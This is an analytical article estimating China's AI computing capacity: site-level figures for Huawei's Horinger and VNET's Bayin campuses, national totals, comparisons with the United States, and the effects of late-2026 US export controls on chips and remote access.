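The interval is wide because each step adds uncertainty. Cooling equipment indicates what a building could support, which may be more than it uses. The 76% is an average for the whole New Area, but Huawei's own halls could be much fuller or emptier. The chip estimate passes one basic test, since it equals 11% of all the 910Cs sold in time to be running by August, a believable share for one of Huawei's main sites.

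Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs for other large AI data centers and reviewed several in depth. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing as Horinger. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the uncertainty interval for Horinger means the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31, so Colossus 2 is far ahead even if Cottier and Bye have badly underestimated Horinger.

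### How much computing fits in a megawatt?

Epoch AI estimates that the Bayin campus has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW:

123,000 ÷ 221 MW = 557 H100e per megawatt.

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centers lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power. In the November comparison, Colossus 2 has fourteen times Horinger's computing, which is about 1.13 million H100e, or 1,200 per megawatt. SpaceX may have added capacity between September and November, which would make the true per-megawatt figure somewhat lower.

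| Site or system | IT power | Computing | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| VNET Bayin | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 557 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | about 1.13 million H100e | about 1,200 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 0.6 MW | 292 H100e | 486 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 0.145 MW | 180 H100e | 1,240 |

The last two rows are a check on the first three. They are calculated from the power draw that ChinaTalk gives for each maker's large AI system and the H100e values of its chips. The results are close to the estimates for whole sites, so the chips explain most of the difference between Memphis and Inner Mongolia. Including its share of the power used by the rest of the system, an Nvidia Blackwell chip draws about 30% more power than a 910C but does more than three times as many calculations.

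The difference between the two Chinese sites means much less. Epoch AI assumes 910C chips at Bayin and almost entirely 910C chips at Horinger, so the gap probably comes from its assumptions about power per chip. The evidence for Bayin is also weaker. Cottier and Bye looked for moving fans and vapor at Horinger, while Epoch AI treats each Bayin building as running three months after its structure was complete, without reporting any such signs. VNET says the campus was designed for large language models, which supports the assumption that it holds AI chips, but not that every hall is full.

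Nvidia's lead over Huawei narrows when chips have to wait for data from memory, as they often do, because Huawei's system has more than twice the memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk calculated that a 400 MW site training a large model could sustain about 248,000 petaflops with Nvidia's GB200 systems and about 128,000 with Huawei's, a ratio of 1.9 instead of the 2.5 in the table.

Huawei's newer chips may not raise the computing per megawatt for a while. Epoch AI expects a sixth building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, adding 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or only about 274 H100e per megawatt. Huawei gave the 950 less silicon than the 910C, probably to reduce the share of chips lost to defects, and at 8-bit precision it is only half as fast as an H100. The chip runs twice as fast at 4-bit precision as at 8-bit, but H100e doesn't count this gain, so it understates what the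 building offers a tenant whose models work well at 4 bits.

### How much does the whole country have?

The official 2,185 EFLOPS could mean two very different amounts. A chip can do about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Xinhua's report doesn't say which the ministry used. One H100 does about 1.98 petaflops at 8 bits and 0.99 at 16 bits. The total therefore equals 1.1 million H100e at 8 bits, or

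2,185,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 = 2.2 million H100e

at 16 bits.

The second reading is much more likely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the official figure for June 2025, 788 EFLOPS, as 16-bit. The figures for Inner Mongolia also fit this reading. At 8 bits, Ulanqab's official 172,000 petaflops would equal only 87,000 H100e, far less than Epoch AI's estimate for the Bayin campus alone, and Horinger New Area's 150,000 petaflops would equal 76,000 H100e, less than Huawei's site there. At 16 bits, both totals are large enough to include these sites and other data centers.

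At Horinger's 476 H100e per megawatt, 2.2 million H100e would need

2.2 million ÷ 476 = about 4,600 MW,

or 19% of SemiAnalysis's total. At Bayin's rate it would be 4,000 MW, or 16%. The true share could be higher, because China also has many weak chips that take a lot of power for each H100e. If every megawatt in the country held 910C systems instead, China would have over 11 million H100e, five times the official amount.

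Two independent estimates start from chips and from workloads instead of official statistics. Both appeared in the spring of 2026 under the title of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented:

| Origin of the chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
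| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| In data centers abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable part, because the sellers are public companies. The smuggling estimate is much less reliable. Zakaria calculated it from 200,000 random combinations of assumptions, and news of a single alleged scheme worth $2.6 billion raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

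Without the chips abroad, the total is about 1.8 million H100e. A reader commented under the article that a government speech had put China's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision, that is 1.6 million H100e. The two numbers come from different kinds of evidence and differ by little more than 10%, which is good support for both. Zakaria's number should be slightly higher because he didn't subtract worn-out chips.

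The second estimate, by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino, starts from what people use AI for. He calculates that chatbots, video generators, recommendation systems and other services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. The largest part, about 50,000, serves companies that build AI into their own software. Roughly 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 between them. He assumes that the chips behind these services are busy 55% of the time, so China needs the equivalent of 431,000 H100s.

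For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised that by half, because he suspects Chinese labs of understating their computing. He then estimated how many such runs the country's labs and state bodies carry out. That came to 298 million H100e-hours a year, or a pool of 128,000 H100e if training clusters work about a quarter of the time. The two parts add up to 558,000. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the AI chips China has acquired are working at any moment:

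558,000 ÷ 20% = 2.8 million H100e.

The two authors compared their results only after finishing, but the match is weaker support than it looks. Corvino calls the choice of rate the most important factor in his calculation, and a rate of 10% gives 5.6 million while 30% gives 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. By his figures, about 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment, 237,000 on services and 34,000 on training. Dividing that by his 20% rate gives 1.4 million, half his result.

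Official statistics and the chip count are therefore the better guides, and they suggest that data centers in China held about 2 million H100e in mid-2026.

### How far behind the United States is China?

Published ratios differ partly because some analysts count chips by location and others by user. A chip that ByteDance rents from the American company Oracle in Malaysia counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

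Epoch AI put the computing power of all leading AI chips sold worldwide at 20 million H100e around the time of ChinaTalk's estimates. Tao cites a US share of about 70%, or about 14 million H100e. By this rough calculation, the US share is nearly eight times the 1.8 million H100e in China, but only five times the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use.

The published figures fall mostly in this range:

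- Late in 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave a ratio of about 8 to 1 for the two countries and 10 to 1 for their leading labs.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives 9 to 1 for the countries.
- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares computing installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. It expects a ratio of 6 or 7 in 2027 if controls don't become much stricter.

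By SemiAnalysis's figures, by contrast, the United States has only 2.3 times as much data center capacity as China. If each American megawatt held 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computing as a Chinese one, as at Colossus 2 compared with Bayin and Horinger, the United States would have 5 to 6 times as much computing. To reach 8 or 9 times, a larger share of American capacity than of Chinese capacity would also have to go to AI. Many older American data halls are less efficient than Colossus 2, so the difference in AI share may matter more than this calculation suggests.

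The gap in chip production is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance. In Epoch AI's full report, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would provide 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's 5.9 million would provide 23 million H100e, about 25 times as much. Even at the ends of the report's intervals that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

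This means that China will find it hard to keep its present ratio of computing to America's with Huawei's chips alone. It does not mean that America has 25 times as much computing as China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China has other chipmakers and foreign chips. The official total grew by about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. That is more than half of Huawei's estimated output for the year, so some of the growth probably came from other suppliers, imports or earlier stocks.

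### The computing that China rents abroad

Chinese hyperscalers also lease data centers in other countries. Everlyn and colleagues expect these leases to double between 2026 and 2029 and approach 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. Their figure leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, because the provider leases or owns the building.

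The 2 GW abroad is small compared with the capacity in China, but Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best chips overseas. If half of the 2 GW held systems as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that half would provide 1.2 million H100e, more than half of the total in China. This is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1 million H100e for remote access. He says the biggest uncertainty in his calculation is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He also allows for projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia.

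Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use this computing for large training runs, because of the delay over long distances. That objection is weak for a large single site, because the chips exchange data inside the building, and engineers in Beijing can start a job in Johor and wait weeks for the result. Distance would matter if a company had to combine chips scattered across several countries. One reader suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle.

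Until November 2026, American export rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but left Chinese companies largely free to rent them abroad (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule to close this gap. According to the agency's announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

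The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

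"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 this comes to about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s.

Systems like those at Colossus 2 would reach that limit with less than 1 MW. Operators can't easily avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds together data centers that share work over a network. The rule therefore covers nearly any site large enough to matter for training a leading model.

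Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, which presumably means systems that choose videos or products for users. That could exempt some of ByteDance's computing for TikTok.

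On 23 November, the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its export blacklist. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of selling Chinese customers access to American chips.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. The leases that SemiAnalysis expects for 2029 also depend on which policy Washington chooses, since a Chinese company has less reason to rent a data hall in Malaysia if it can't get chips to put in it.

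### Are China's new buildings waiting for chips?

Some of these data centers are probably waiting for chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply roughly 1.5 to 1.8 kW per chip. At that power, Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill 2.3 to 2.7 GW. SemiAnalysis counts about 20 GW of dated pipeline. If half of that is for AI, Huawei would need about four years at its 2026 rate to fill that half. Chips from other Chinese makers and imports would shorten the wait.

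Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower kind of memory and another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Domestic HBM is enough for only about 240,000 chips. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

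The chip shortage may have delayed Building 4 at Horinger. The building was structurally complete in February 2025 apart from several cooling towers, but Epoch AI found no clear signs that it was running until May 2026. The missing towers could also explain the delay, but a company without chips has little reason to hurry the cooling, so the images can't show which caused it.

ChinaTalk wrote that many Chinese data centers stood idle, partly for lack of advanced chips, and that Tencent had cut its capital spending by 25% in a year for the same reason. The big companies have since raised their spending sharply, so the shortage no longer keeps them from investing.

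But an empty hall with power and cooling is also an advantage, because it lets a company use new chips within months. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building with AI servers. Between May and August 2026, one new building nearly doubled Horinger's computing, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e. Without a building ready, a company would have to wait much longer to use the same chips. Even Tan and colleagues, who emphasize China's speed, report that Galaxy's first phase took up to a year.

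The H200 would be the biggest test of this advantage. The United States has started to license exports of the chip, which matches an H100 in arithmetic speed and has better memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what would happen if America exported three million of them in 2026. They would provide 3 million H100e, more than all the AI computing now in China. With its share of the server and network, each H200 draws about 1.3 kW, so the sum is

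3 million × 1.3 kW = 3.9 GW.

China couldn't build that much quickly, but it already has a good deal of unused capacity. In September, VNET alone had 330 MW in service that customers weren't yet using, enough for about 250,000 H200s if the halls are suitable for them.

Some halls with too little power for Huawei's best machines could still become useful AI data centers if American chips arrived, because H200 servers need less power per rack. Huawei spreads a CloudMatrix384 over 16 racks, each of which needs nearly 38 kW. An H200 server with eight chips draws at most 10.2 kW, so one would fit in each of the 12 kW cabinets that ByteDance plans for the second phase of its Datong campus. With one server in each, the 15,604 cabinets would hold about 125,000 H200s, more computing than Horinger has now.

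It is uncertain how many H200s will reach China. TIME reported that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chip, and Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to forgo American chips to make the country self-reliant. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia has a limited supply of H200s and that license conditions may be strict. If Washington cuts off the H200 and enforces its other controls, China's computing capacity will depend mainly on its own chipmakers. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would then have 17 times as much computing as China in 2030 if those chipmakers expand slowly, and 5 times as much if they expand quickly.
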